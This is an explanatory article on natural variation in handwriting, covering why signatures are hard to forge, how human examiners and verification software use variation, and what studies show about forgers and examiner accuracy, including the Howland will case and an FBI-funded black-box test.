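# Natural variation in handwriting: why it is hard to forge, and whether detectors can rely on it

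## What is natural variation in handwriting, and what is a detector looking for?

Natural variation in handwriting is the difference among one person's repeated, freely written samples of the same thing. Someone who signs ten cheques in a row produces ten similar signatures, no two of them identical. One may have a rounder loop, another a longer last stroke, and the pen may leave the paper in one but not in another. Forensic document examiners, who compare handwriting for courts and investigators, use these differences to judge whether a signature is genuine. Signature verification software, used by banks and others, must also account for them. Both must distinguish a good forgery from a genuine signature that came out a little differently.

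Natural variation covers only what is normal for the writer. *Forensic Document Examination* (2025), a glossary from the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, ties it to the writer's habits and has a separate term, accidental characteristic, for a one-off oddity that the writer would probably not repeat. A writer's normal deviations together make up the range of variation. A 2021 report by the expert group on handwriting examination at NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates this range with six ways of constructing a capital E. A writer who uses one or two of them has narrow variation, and one who uses three or four has wide variation. Five or six would be more than examiners expect from one person, unless that person was changing the writing on purpose.

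Examiners have mostly judged this range by eye. Cox and Neumark (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration of Handwriting Theory With Regard to Natural Variation*, measured it for one writer, who had signed 765 bank cheques over 40 years. They wrote a program that compared all 292,230 possible pairs of signatures pixel by pixel and computed the percentage of overlap for each pair. The results supported the premise that nobody writes exactly the same way twice. This was a fairly hard test of the premise because a certified examiner had rated the writer as highly skilled and consistent, but a study of one writer cannot show how much the range differs from person to person.

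Between-writer variation is how much handwriting differs from person to person, and without it a signature would be useless as identification. Examiners believe that handwriting features vary more between people than within one person's writing. That may well be right, but the NIST group noted that nobody had rigorously studied the statistics of those features, apart from a preliminary study.

### Ink, images and pen recordings

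A comparison starts with a questioned signature, whose authorship is in doubt, and a set of reference signatures known to be genuine, also called exemplars or knowns. How much can be compared depends on what information about the act of writing has been preserved.

An offline signature is ink on paper, or an image of it. An online signature is a recording of the movement, a time series of pen position and often pressure. *SVC-onGoing* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes a signature verification competition that used both good and poor recordings. An office tablet with a stylus recorded horizontal and vertical position, pressure, the time of each sample and the pen's path while it was off the surface. When people signed on their own phones with a finger, the phones recorded only position and time. One person's signatures also vary more on phones, partly because a finger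 is less precise than a stylus and partly because phone sensors are worse.

Pen dynamics are the speed, rhythm, pressure and pen lifts of writing, and most of this information is missing from an offline signature. Ink still holds traces of it, because a slow, careful line tends to look shaky and a fast one smooth. An examiner can classify the speed of ink writing as slow, moderate or rapid but cannot measure it precisely, according to the AAFS Standards Board. A program that works from a scan has even less information, since its input is a grid of grey or colour values.

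### What the forger knows

People use the word "forgery" for very different acts, and the useful way to sort them is by what the forger has to work with.

| Kind | What the forger has | What the forger does |
|---|---|---|
| Random forgery | Nothing about the target's signature | Offers their own signature as the target's |
| Blind forgery | The target's name | Writes the name without having seen the signature |
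| Static skilled forgery | An image of the signature | Practises the shape and imitates it |
| Dynamic skilled forgery | The image and the movement, seen live or on video | Imitates both |
| Traced forgery | A genuine signature to use as a guide | Follows the line |
| Disguised signature | Their own signature | Alters it, so as to deny it later |
| Replay | A recording or copy of a genuine signature | Submits it again, exactly or with small changes |
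| Generative forgery | Samples of the target's writing and a suitable algorithm | Has the algorithm produce a new signature |

The classes of human imitation largely follow a scheme that *Introduction to Presentation Attacks in Signature Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Tolosana and colleagues, 2023) adopted from earlier work. The boundaries between the classes are not always clear. A forger can trace movement as well as shape by following a pointer that moves across the screen at the original writer's speed. In a "regained" forgery, the forger has only an image but uses software to reconstruct how the pen probably moved. Examiners call a freehand imitation a simulated signature, though the AAFS Standards Board counts tracing as simulation too.

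"Skilled" is the least precise of these terms. For the *BiosecurID* (2021) database, volunteers forged signatures at four levels of knowledge: immediately after a single look at the written signature, with a minute to practise, after seeing the movement three times and practising, and after watching it as often as they liked. *Distinctiveness, complexity, and repeatability of online signature templates* (2018) uses "skilled" for forgers who had watched an animation of the target signature and "highly skilled" for those who traced over the movement on a screen. Neither is equivalent to forgery by a professional criminal with a month to prepare.

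Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues recount an experiment on the BiosecurID signatures in which an offline verifier lost accuracy only against the best forgeries, while an online verifier got worse step by step as the forgers learned more. The experimenters concluded that as forgeries get better, the movement improves most.

Unlike a forgery, a disguised signature is written by the genuine writer, who wants it to be rejected, so a verifier that rejects it does what the writer hoped. The AAFS Standards Board leaves the question of intent to the judge or jury.

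A replay attack requires no skill with a pen. *Audio-Visual Biometric Recognition and Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) defines replay for faces and voices as playing a recording in front of the sensor. To replay a signature, an attacker would need the pen data. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that many traditional systems store pen coordinates without extra protection. Anyone who steals these coordinates can make a very good forgery with little effort.

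In 2003, ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Examination of Handwritten Items* already advised examiners to consider that a computer might have produced an imitation. Researchers also build tools that imitate handwriting to defend against forgery. In *Intrapersonal Parameter Optimization for Offline Handwritten Signature Augmentation*, Maruyama, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) made artificial variants of genuine signatures because a verifier usually has too few real ones to learn from.

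### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier turns a comparison into a score, then accepts or rejects the signature according to a threshold. As an invented example, suppose a verifier measures only how long a signature takes and accepts any that is quicker than the threshold. A woman takes 2.0 seconds on average to sign her name, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A forger who has learned the shape averages about 2.3 seconds, because careful copying is slower than writing, with the same standard deviation. Both sets of times follow a normal, bell-shaped curve.

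| Threshold (seconds) | Genuine signatures rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 2.10 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2.15 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.20 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The false rejection rate is the share of genuine signatures rejected, and the false acceptance rate is the share of forgeries accepted. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Both rates are 6.7% at a threshold of 2.15 seconds, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a verifier's performance in one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

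Few banks would run a system at its equal error rate (EER), where the share of forgeries accepted equals the share of genuine signatures rejected. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested a verifier with an EER of about 4% for signatures written with a stylus. When set strictly enough to accept only 0.5% of forgeries, it rejected around 20% of genuine stylus signatures and more than 40% of those written with a finger on a phone. An EER is also hard to interpret without knowing which forgeries were tested. On one set of stylus signatures, the same verifier had an EER of 1.91% against random forgeries and 5.83% against skilled ones.

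### Variation as noise and as evidence

In the invented example, the woman's natural variation is noise that the verifier has to tolerate, so it also has to tolerate the same variation in a forger. If she took exactly 2.0 seconds every time, the bank could set the threshold at 2.01, never turn her away, and stop nearly every forgery. If her standard deviation were 0.2 seconds and the forger's stayed at 0.1, the two error rates would be equal at a threshold of 2.2 seconds, and the EER would be 15.9%.

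*Offline signature authenticity verification through unambiguously connected skeleton segments* (2017) states the standard ideal in the engineering literature, which is to find features that differ as much as possible between people and as little as possible within one person's signatures. Natural variation already makes a writer's own signatures differ, and a skilled forgery also shrinks the difference between the forger and the target. More reference signatures help because they show more clearly what is normal for the writer. In tests of *GAFSV-Net* (2026), a verifier for pen recordings, going from one reference signature to four cut the equal error rate (EER) from 10.71% to 5.94% on one collection and from 15.46% to a still substantial 11.55% on another.

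Too little variation can also be evidence of forgery. Suppose a forger uses a device that signs in exactly 2.00 seconds every time. Each signature passes every threshold in the table. But five such signatures should raise suspicion, because the chance that the real signer would come within a hundredth of a second of 2.00 five times in a row is about three in a million. Examiners apply the same reasoning to handwriting in ink. Cox and Neumark write that little or no variation between two or more signatures calls their genuineness into question, and the NIST group treats repeated words that match exactly when overlaid as a sign of a manipulated document.

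A forgery can also vary in the wrong way. A forger might average 2.0 seconds but range from 1.6 to 2.4, or might get the timing right but vary the one letter that the signer always forms the same way.

A verifier that scores a signature by its distance from the references gives its best score to an exact copy, so a stricter threshold won't catch one. Catching a copy requires a separate check for signatures that are too close, using either several questioned signatures or the original that the forger copied. A single signature that took 2.00 seconds is unremarkable. If the forger's device drew its timings at random from the woman's own distribution, with a mean of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1, duration would not reveal the forgery, however many signatures the bank collected. Doing the same for a whole signature, with its many features and the links between them, would be much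 harder, and a machine may not be able to do it.

### What it would mean to rely on variation

An examiner working with ink on paper estimates the range of variation in the reference signatures and judges whether the questioned signature falls within it. The NIST group asks examiners to consider how often features as similar as those observed occur in one person's writing, and how often they occur in the writing of different people, by chance or by imitation. Both answers depend on the quality of the references. Textbooks recommend minimums ranging from 6 to 20 known signatures, and examiners decide for themselves how many are enough. If an examiner discards odd-looking references without a good reason, the range will be too narrow, and a genuine signature will be more likely to look false. Examiners also rely on forgers being unable to match the shape of a signature and write fluently at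 the same time.

Software with a pen recording can check that fluency directly. The recording gives the pen's position at every instant, so once the software has aligned two recordings in time, it can compare their speed and pressure stroke by stroke. Its makers expect that a forger who gets the outline right will still get the movement wrong. In one collection used in the GAFSV-Net tests, the forgers did tend to reproduce the overall shape and miss the fine pattern of speed. The software could also keep earlier submissions and flag a new one that is almost identical to one of them.

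Software that has only an image must rely on variation in shape, which is what a static forger practises. It usually learns this variation from genuine signatures alone because, according to *Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2015), a realistic system has no forgeries of its enrolled users to train on. The software can still catch an image that overlaps a known signature too exactly, but a machine that varied the shape slightly each time would get past that check without having to reproduce any movement.

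## Why does nobody sign the same way twice, and why is that hard to copy?

Signing is a fast movement that most adults have practised until it takes almost no attention. Children have to guide the pen as they write, and *Prediction of Grade, Gender, and Academic Performance of Children and Teenagers* (2026) treats their handwriting as a skill that is still becoming automatic. An adult prepares a series of strokes before the pen starts moving, and the hand makes them too quickly for the eye to check each one, so small errors appear in the signature uncorrected.

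*Dynamic signatures* (Linden, Marquis and colleagues, 2018) traces natural variation to both planning and carrying out the movement. The brain has to prepare the signature, and muscles in the shoulder, wrist, hand and fingers then have to act together. People do not repeat movements as exactly as machines do, so their signatures vary even when nothing around them changes.

Linden, Marquis and Mazzella (2017), in *Forensic analysis of digital dynamic signatures*, checked that such differences come from the writer and not the recording equipment. An autopen, a machine that reproduces a stored signature, signed a digitizing tablet 75 times, and the lines of twenty of these signatures matched almost exactly when overlaid. Three students then signed 30 times each, ten times on each of three days. Within a day, a student's signing times usually stayed within about a tenth of a second of each other,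 but both the times and the pattern of speed often shifted noticeably from one day to the next. One student, who had changed her signature only three months earlier, seemed to get slower every day.

### A model of the movement

The sigma-lognormal model describes how a signature can come out slightly differently each time. It treats writing as a series of strokes, each the result of one command to the muscles. The pen speeds up quickly and slows down more gradually, and its speed over time follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve with a stretched right-hand side. Each stroke usually begins before the previous one has ended, so the movement flows. For signatures, Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Complexity in Pen- and Touch-Based Signature Biometrics*, give the speed of stroke *i* at time *t* as

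$$s_i(t) = \frac{D_i}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_i\,(t - t_{0i})}\; e^{-z_i(t)^2/2}, \qquad z_i(t) = \frac{\ln(t - t_{0i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The velocity of the pen is the sum of all the strokes, each with its own direction:

$$v(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(t) \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta_i(t) \\ \sin\theta_i(t) \end{bmatrix}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of strokes |
| $t_{0i}$ | Time at which the stroke's command starts |
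| $D_i$ | Length of the stroke |
| $\mu_i$ | Delay before the hand responds, on a logarithmic scale |
| $\sigma_i$ | How spread out the response is, on a logarithmic scale |
| $\theta_i(t)$ | Direction of the stroke, which turns from a start angle to an end angle |

Each stroke is an arc because its direction turns steadily. *Image-driven Robot Drawing with Rapid Lognormal Movements* (2025), which applies the model to a drawing robot, justifies the arc by assuming that the wrist or elbow rotates.

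Suppose, as an invented example, that a writer makes two straight 10 mm strokes, one to the right and one upward. Each takes 0.1 seconds to cover half its length, and $\sigma$ is 0.3. If the second command comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the strokes overlap and the pen cuts the corner, missing it by about 2.8 mm. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, it misses by only about 2.2 mm. The end point is the same either way, because each stroke still covers its full length. Making the first stroke 5% longer shifts everything after it by half a millimetre. A signature with twenty strokes has 120 of these values. If they all vary a little, the writer's signatures look alike but never match, and programs can generate artificial signatures in the same way.

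The model fits real writing closely. Tanaka, Vargo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pen Strokes to Sleep States*, report a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.1 decibels, with a standard deviation of 4.4. At 24 decibels, the recorded movement has about 250 times as much energy as the error, so the typical error in velocity is about 6%. Their writers were university students who drew circles, triangles and squares and wrote two short Japanese phrases. Tolosana and colleagues got about 25 decibels on two collections of real signatures.

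A close fit is limited evidence about muscles, because the software chooses how many strokes to use, and enough overlapping curves can reproduce almost any smooth movement. A stronger test is whether the model also predicts how much people vary. *Omnis Prædictio* (Leiva, Vatavu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 7,200 touchscreen gestures by 18 people, and its estimates of features such as length and duration correlated with the real values at above 0.9 on average. But the estimates were for a whole group of users drawing simple shapes, and one person's signature is harder to predict.

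Some of the variation reflects the state of the writer's body. Tanaka and colleagues had 13 students write three times a day for 28 days while a ring recorded their heart rate and sleep. They trained a program on each student's strokes to pick out the quarter of days that followed the worst nights. The program scored between 0.35 and 0.44, depending on the measure of sleep, where guessing would score 0.25. This link is far too weak to explain most of the day-to-day variation.

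### The forger's dilemma

A forger who has only the finished signature can see where the pen went but can only guess at the timing. According to Chatzisterkotis (2015), in *An examination of quantitative methods for Forensic Signature Analysis*, a convincing forgery must be both accurate in shape and fluent, but the ways of achieving the two conflict.

A forger who aims for accuracy looks at the model, draws a piece of it, compares and adjusts. This checking slows the pen, which makes tremors in the hand more visible. The forger may also stop or lift the pen where the real signer would have carried on, leave blunt ends on the strokes, or press evenly where the signer's pressure would rise and fall. Writing at the signer's speed avoids these signs but leaves no time for checking. The forger then has to rely on practised movements, and the ones they have practised most are their own, so their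 usual proportions, spacing and letter joins reappear. They can learn new movements with practice, but the signer has been practising theirs for years.

Early experiments fit this account. Chatzisterkotis describes a comparison by van Gemmert and van Galen in which forgers successfully copied the size and slope of handwriting but took longer to start and wrote more slowly. They also applied force to the pen in smaller, more frequent pulses, as one would expect from someone steering it bit by bit. The study was very small and used ordinary handwriting rather than signatures.

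The University of Kent collected a much larger set of forgeries, which Chatzisterkotis analysed. Ten people gave 15 genuine signatures each, and 140 volunteers each produced nine forgeries, for a total of 1,260. The volunteers could practise for as long as they liked with the original in view. They wrote with an inking pen on paper laid over a tablet, so signing felt normal while the tablet recorded the movement. Forgeries took 14.6 seconds on average, against 3.2 seconds for genuine signatures, and their average horizontal speed was about a third of the genuine speed. Of the 15 features compared, 11 differed significantly. Slant, width and the number of pen lifts did not, although textbooks list extra pen lifts as a sign of forgery.

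These volunteers clearly chose accuracy over speed, perhaps because nobody told them that speed mattered. Chatzisterkotis calls the 11 out of 15 an accuracy of 73%, but it is the share of features whose values differed between the two groups, not the share of individual forgeries anyone could have caught. The experiment cannot show whether training helps, because it had no untrained group. Chatzisterkotis draws opposite conclusions on that point in the thesis's abstract and discussion.

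Belem de Oliveira and Guest (2015), in *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy*, measured the effect of practice, also at Kent. Fifteen forgers copied signatures from a paper image, and a commercial verifier scored each attempt out of 100. On simple signatures, most forgers improved over five attempts. On medium ones, their average scores stayed fairly flat, and on complex ones they rose and fell irregularly. For all three types, most attempts scored below 80. The forgers saw their scores but were not told what they had got wrong, so a well-coached forger could probably do better.

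Linton Mohammed, Bryan Found and their colleagues have studied whether a person's style of signing affects these results. For *Dynamic Character of Disguise Behavior for Text-Based, Mixed, and Stylized Signatures* (2011), they recorded 1,800 signatures from 90 people, who signed normally, disguised their signatures and imitated their own. In a 2015 study, the group compared genuine signatures with simulated ones. According to *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, stroke duration, stroke speed and pen pressure distinguished the two whatever the writer's style, but smoothness and size did not do so consistently.

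Pressure is the least settled of these measures. Examiners long believed that forgers press harder because they are under stress, but Linden and colleagues' 2018 review cites recent studies that contradict this. Chatzisterkotis says that the Kent forgers pressed harder on average but gives averages that show the opposite. The equipment may explain some of this disagreement. In the autopen test, the pressure readings varied so much with where the machine signed on the tablet that the experimenters stopped using them.

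### Do forgers fail on variation or on fluency?

These results could mean that variation itself is hard to forge, because a forger cannot reproduce the particular way someone's signatures differ from each other. Or they could mean only that forgers fail to write fluently, and nobody ever requires them to reproduce variation.

The 2017 experiment by Linden and colleagues is the best test of this. Twenty students and staff at a school of criminal justice practised imitating three students' signatures from scanned samples. All three signatures were short, consisting of initials written in one or two strokes. Each imitator wrote three copies of each signature and picked the best by eye. The experimenters then checked, one feature at a time, whether the copy fell within the range of the 30 genuine signatures.

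| Feature | Signature A | Signature B | Signature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth line | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Number of stops | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Shape | 70% | 55% | 80% |
| Pattern of speed | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Signing time | 35% | 45% | 15% |
| Height and width | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Length of the pen's path | 35% | 25% | 15% |

*Share of the 20 imitations that fell within the genuine signer's range*

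The imitators' lines were mostly smooth, and few had extra stops, so fluency cannot fully explain why signatures are hard to copy, at least for signatures this short. The imitators did much worse at matching signing time, size and the length of the pen's path. The experimenters concluded that no imitation passed as genuine when they considered all the features together, but they knew which signatures were imitations when they judged them.

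None of this shows that variation is hard to forge. A forger who wrote the signer's average signature every time, with no variation, would score 100% in every row of the table. The imitators failed because their signatures were too large, too slow or otherwise too far from the signer's average. In this test, the signer's variation sets how far from that average a signature can be and still fall within the accepted range, as it did in the earlier example of the woman's signing times.

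Variation also helps the signer because the forger does not know how much the signature normally varies. A few specimens on paper give some idea of how much the shape changes, but none of how much the timing does. The pattern of variation differs from person to person. In *Bayesian evaluation of dynamic signatures in operational conditions*, Linden, Bozza and colleagues collected signatures from three people over 18 months and recruited 57 forgers for a contest with a reward for the best. The forgers had six specimens and 15 minutes to practise, and could discard any attempt they disliked. A statistical model that used three measurements at a time classified more than 90% of the signatures correctly, even with only five reference signatures. The experimenters had chosen the measurements from 34,220 possible combinations because they worked best on these signatures, so the figure is probably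 slightly too high. The best measurements differed between signers, so a forger would have to guess which details the signer keeps constant.

None of these experiments tested whether people can forge variation itself, which would require collecting a batch of signatures from each forger and comparing its spread with that of the signer's own signatures. In the 2017 data, however, each imitator's three copies resembled each other. When the experimenters took one imitator's copies as the reference, they could tell 16 of the other 19 imitators apart from that person by their speed and acceleration. A forger seems to settle into a personal version of the target signature and vary around that. A batch of forged cheques would then show natural variation, but around the forger's version of the signature instead of the signer's.

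For a single questioned signature, the second reading is closer to the truth, if "fluency" includes the hidden timing of the movement as well as the look of the line. People fail to copy a signature because they cannot match the signer's movement and size at the same time. They have hardly ever had to match the signer's variation.

### What widens a writer's variation

If variation gives a forger more room for error, anything that makes a writer less consistent should help the forger. Awkward posture seems to have only a small effect on consistency. Journal of Forensic Document Examination's *Table of Contents and Abstracts* (2008) includes a study by Sciacca and colleagues in which 12 people wrote two sets of words 32 times in capitals and 32 times in lower case, first at a table and then kneeling on the floor. Kneeling increased their variation only slightly. In lower case, the writers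 differed from each other twice as much as from themselves, but in capitals they differed from each other no more than from themselves. The usual assumption that writers differ more from each other than from themselves therefore depends on what they are writing.

The writing surface affects a signature more than the writer's posture does. According to Linden and colleagues, signatures change more when the writer signs on a vertical surface or a handheld board. They also cite work by Thiéry and colleagues suggesting that signatures vary more from day to day than between positions. Reference signatures from a single day would make a writer's range of variation look too narrow.

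People sign more slowly as they age, but it is less clear that their signatures become more variable. The 2018 review lists greater variability among the normal effects of ageing on movement, but it also cites a study by Guest that found older people's signatures slower and no less reproducible. Galbally and colleagues followed signers for 15 months and found that the movement changed more than the shape, which is a problem for anyone relying on old recordings. Parkinson's disease makes writing smaller and slower, with a long slowdown at the end of strokes.

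Alcohol makes writing more irregular, though not in the same way for everyone. Shin and Okuyama found that it raised pen speed by 22%, cut pressure by 30% and shortened signing time by 8.8%, with the strongest effect about 35 minutes after drinking. But most of the 73 drinkers Asicioglu and Turan studied took longer to write. Lack of sleep seems to affect signatures less than longer texts, since even a tired person can usually concentrate for a few seconds. The effects of drugs depend on the drug, the dose and the person, and some of the studies are tiny, such as the one on cannabis, which had five participants.

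A signature made shaky by illness is still hard to forge, because the forger has to reproduce the rhythm of the shaking. In a test by Harralson, Teulings and Farley, described in an abstract in the Journal of Forensic Document Examination, 12 people copied the writing of a healthy person, a person with essential tremor and a person with Parkinson's disease. The copies differed from all three originals in duration and speed, and the frequencies in the movement differed too. Slowness and tremor can be signs of either illness or forgery, and an examiner who has only the ink would have a harder time telling which.

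Signing with a finger instead of a pen makes verification much harder. Tolosana and colleagues cite several tests in which verifiers had equal error rates of around 20% against skilled forgeries written with a finger. In one of those tests, the error rate against random forgeries was below 1%. In *The Research on the Handwriting Stability in Different Devices and Conditions* (Lai, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), 30 people wrote Chinese, English and numbers on three tablets, and their writing was easier to tell apart when they used a stylus than when they used a finger. Because tablets are slippery, adults press harder and write larger and faster on them than on paper, though experienced writers in a study by Gerth and colleagues had adapted after as few as ten repetitions.

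### What makes a signature easy to copy

Examiners generally expect simple signatures to be the easiest to forge. Simple signatures have fewer strokes to get right, and short ones take less time to learn. In the Kent practice experiment, signatures with a shorter line were easier to forge, and practice helped most with the simple ones.

Found and Rogers, two Australian researchers, tried to put a number on complexity. They counted the turning points in the line, *T*, and the places where it crosses or retraces itself, *I*, and worked out three scores:

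| Complexity | Score |
|---|---|
| High | 0.341*T* + 0.240*I* − 9.418 |
| Medium | 0.169*T* + 0.087*I* − 2.915 |
| Low | 0.099*T* − 0.026*I* − 1.508 |

The signature belongs to the class with the highest score. With 14 turning points and 6 crossings, the scores are about −3.20, −0.03 and −0.28, so the signature has medium complexity.

The formula predicts how complex examiners will think a signature is, which may not be how hard it is to forge. Even its predictions of examiners' ratings have had mixed accuracy. In a check by Found and Rogers, it agreed with examiners on 72.9% of the classifications. When Chatzisterkotis applied it to 150 signatures and asked three examiners to rate them, it matched at least one examiner on 53%, only slightly better than the 46% or so expected from picking a class at random.

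Researchers do not agree on which signatures are complex. Tolosana and colleagues measure complexity by the number of strokes in the sigma-lognormal model, classing signatures that look like ordinary handwriting as highly complex and simple illegible flourishes as low in complexity. The assessors who sorted signatures for Belem de Oliveira and Guest did roughly the opposite, tending to rate legible signatures as easy to forge and symbols with an unclear stroke order as hard.

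Forgers may also misjudge which signatures are hard to copy. Tolosana and colleagues describe an experiment by Pepe and colleagues in which 17 people tried to copy one complex and one simple signature. Beforehand, 15 expected the complex one to be harder, but afterwards 12 of the 17 said the simple one had been harder.

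## How do forensic examiners use variation, and how often are they right?

Most forensic document examiners use a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification) to judge whether a questioned signature falls within a writer's range of variation. The US Department of Justice described its laboratories' version in background material for proposed rules on expert testimony.

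The examiner first looks at the questioned writing and the references separately, under magnification and good light, to see whether each is original ink and was written freely. The examiner also checks that the references are consistent with one another, since a set that mixed two people's writing would give a false range of variation. The examiner then compares the samples side by side, looking at the letters' shapes, relative heights, spacing, joins and position on the baseline, and at how strokes begin and end.

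The examiner has to decide what each difference means. Suppose the leg of the capital R ends on the line in every reference but well below it in the questioned signature. This may be a forger's mistake, or the writer may do it occasionally and the references happen not to include an example. If the writer extends the leg below the line at random in one signature out of 20, there is a 74% chance that six references contain no example. With ten references the chance is 60%, and with twenty it is 36%. An examiner who treated every unfamiliar feature as the work of another person would reject many genuine signatures.

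Examiners also consider a writer's skill. According to the Department of Justice, the method assumes that nobody can suddenly write better than their skill allows, so a fluent, well-controlled signature is evidence that a clumsy writer did not forge it. A clumsy signature is weaker evidence that a skilled writer did not write it, because skilled writers can write badly on purpose.

The examiner ends with an opinion on a scale from identification to elimination, and another examiner reviews the work. Poor photocopies, too few reference samples or a very simple signature may prevent a firm opinion.

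### When two signatures match too well

In a famous American case, the evidence of forgery was that two signatures had no visible differences at all.

Sylvia Ann Howland of Massachusetts died in 1865 and left about two million dollars, roughly half of it in trust for her niece, Hetty Robinson. Robinson produced an earlier will that gave her everything, with an added page that revoked all other wills, including later ones. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*, both sides accepted the signature on the earlier will as genuine. The executor's experts testified that the signature on the added page had been traced from it.

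One of those experts was Benjamin Peirce, a mathematics professor at Harvard, whose son Charles, later a well-known philosopher, did the measuring. According to an account quoted on the blog Reading the Markets (2009), Charles compared photographic enlargements of 42 genuine signatures, each with 30 downstrokes, and noted which downstrokes fell in the same position. The 42 signatures form 861 pairs, which makes 25,830 comparisons of downstrokes, and 5,325 of these (about 20.6%) coincided.

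Benjamin Peirce treated each downstroke as an independent event. If each coincides with probability $p$, the chance that all 30 do is

$$P = p^{30}$$

He told the court that this would happen by chance once in 2,666 million million million times. The counts above give about once in 375 million million million, which leads to the same conclusion. His figure would require a coincidence rate of about 19.3%, so he may have worked from slightly different counts.

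The independence assumption is a much bigger problem. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a match in one downstroke doesn't change the probability of a match in the others, but in a signature it makes the others much more likely to match too. When two signatures have the same size, slant and spacing, most of their downstrokes will line up. When one has a longer first stroke, everything after it shifts, as in the earlier example of the two overlapping strokes.

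Even a little clustering greatly changes the result. Suppose that 2% of pairs agree closely in size and slant, so that each downstroke coincides 65% of the time, and that the rate in all other pairs is 19.7%. The overall rate is still 20.6%, but the chance that all 30 downstrokes coincide is now about one in 20 million. These percentages are invented, and 861 pairs are far too few to show the real ones. If Howland had signed both pages at one sitting, the two signatures would probably also have been more alike than signatures from different years.

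A probability of one in 20 million would still be strong evidence of tracing, so the weakness in Peirce's argument affects his certainty more than his conclusion. The jury never considered the question because Justice Clifford dismissed the case on other grounds. Massachusetts law barred Robinson from testifying about an agreement with someone who had died, and without that testimony she could not prove the agreement existed.

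### How far has anyone measured the range?

Few people since the Peirces have measured how much one person's signatures differ. Cox and Neumark, who did so with one writer's cheques, note that researchers have studied statistically whether handwriting differs from person to person but have published little on natural variation.

The body of work on individuality is larger. The Department of Justice cites a study in which Sargur Srihari and colleagues used software to compare the writing of 1,500 people and concluded that eight characteristics were enough to identify the writer of a sample with 98% confidence. In another study, 49 examiners could tell apart the writing of 52 adults who had learned the same handwriting style at the same elementary school 40 years earlier. Neither result gives an examiner a figure for how much a particular person's writing varies.

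Jarman, Harden and Manzolillo (1999), in *Handwriting Examination*, tried to produce such figures. They laid a transparent sheet with a 2 mm grid over 500 handwriting samples, measured the heights of letters, and turned the heights into 78 ratios, such as a small letter's height relative to the capital in the same word. Each person's profile recorded the average of these ratios and how much they varied. A statistical procedure then grouped together people whose profiles it could not distinguish. Examiners say they do something similar, but without numbers. However, each person had written their whole sample in one sitting, so the profiles could not include variation from one day to the next.

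*The Use of Simple Dimensional Measurements in the Analysis of Simulated Signatures* (2012) measured the natural variation in width, height and the ratio between them, using 29 genuine examples of a simple signature and 28 of a complex one. Twenty people then made 12 copies of each on lined and plain paper. The measurements give an examiner some information about size in those two signatures, but each new case involves a different writer.

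Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* that there is no generally accepted numerical model for deciding who wrote something. Some forensic scientists want examiners to report a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed features if the suspected writer wrote the text divided by their probability if someone else did. If a letter form appears in 90% of one person's signatures and 10% of other people's, the ratio is 9. But an examiner who believes that only 5% of other people's signatures contain it will report 18, and making the same mistake with five features and multiplying the ratios would overstate the evidence by a factor of 32. Multiplying the ratios also has Peirce's problem, because features of handwriting are not independent.

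Examiners do seem to misjudge how common handwriting features are. Kristy Martire and colleagues tested such estimates, and Martire noted in *Can estimates from forensic handwriting experts be trusted in court?* (2018) that even the experts' error rate was large enough to raise doubts. She advised courts to be cautious about likelihood ratios based on experience. Few examiners report such ratios. Of the 86 in the study by Hicklin and colleagues, 76 did not use them or any other measure of probability.

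### The demand for testing

Without a model, the case for handwriting examination depends on how often examiners are right. Their ordinary work can't show this, because they rarely find out for certain who wrote a document. Found and Rogers (2003), in *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program*, trace the pressure for proper tests to a 1989 law review article by Risinger, Denbeaux and Saks, and to the 1995 Starzecpyzel ruling, in which the judge held that handwriting identification was not a science but still let examiners testify as experts.

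In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote that the scientific basis for handwriting comparisons "needs to be strengthened". It found only limited research on how reliable examiners were, but thought the comparisons might have a scientific basis, "at least in the absence of intentional obfuscation or forgery".

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that when a method depends on human judgment, the only way to establish its validity is to test how often examiners are right. In what the council called a black-box test, testers who know the true answer check the examiner's conclusion, regardless of the reasoning behind it. NIST's expert group also asked for more research on error rates in its 2021 report.

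The main reply to this criticism is an FBI-funded study by Hicklin and colleagues. David Weitz, a Harvard physicist who oversaw the journal's review of the study, told Scientific American that he thought it was important as a serious scientific study of forensic analysis, because he was not always convinced that people in that field worked scientifically.

### What 86 examiners got right and wrong

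The examiners came mostly from government laboratories, and half had at least 16 years of experience. Each received 100 comparisons over about ten months. A comparison contained one questioned sample, usually about half a page, and between one and five pages by a known writer. The examiners worked from digital images and chose one of five conclusions. The same person had written the questioned and known samples in 44 of the 100 comparisons, but the examiners did not know this proportion.

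The study team made 180 sets from the writing of 230 people. To find pairs of writers with similar handwriting, the team used a computer program and laypeople's judgments, and then examiners on the team threw out pairs they considered easy. This made the test harder than comparing the writing of two people chosen at random. Most participants (80%) thought the overall difficulty was similar to that of their casework.

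| Conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

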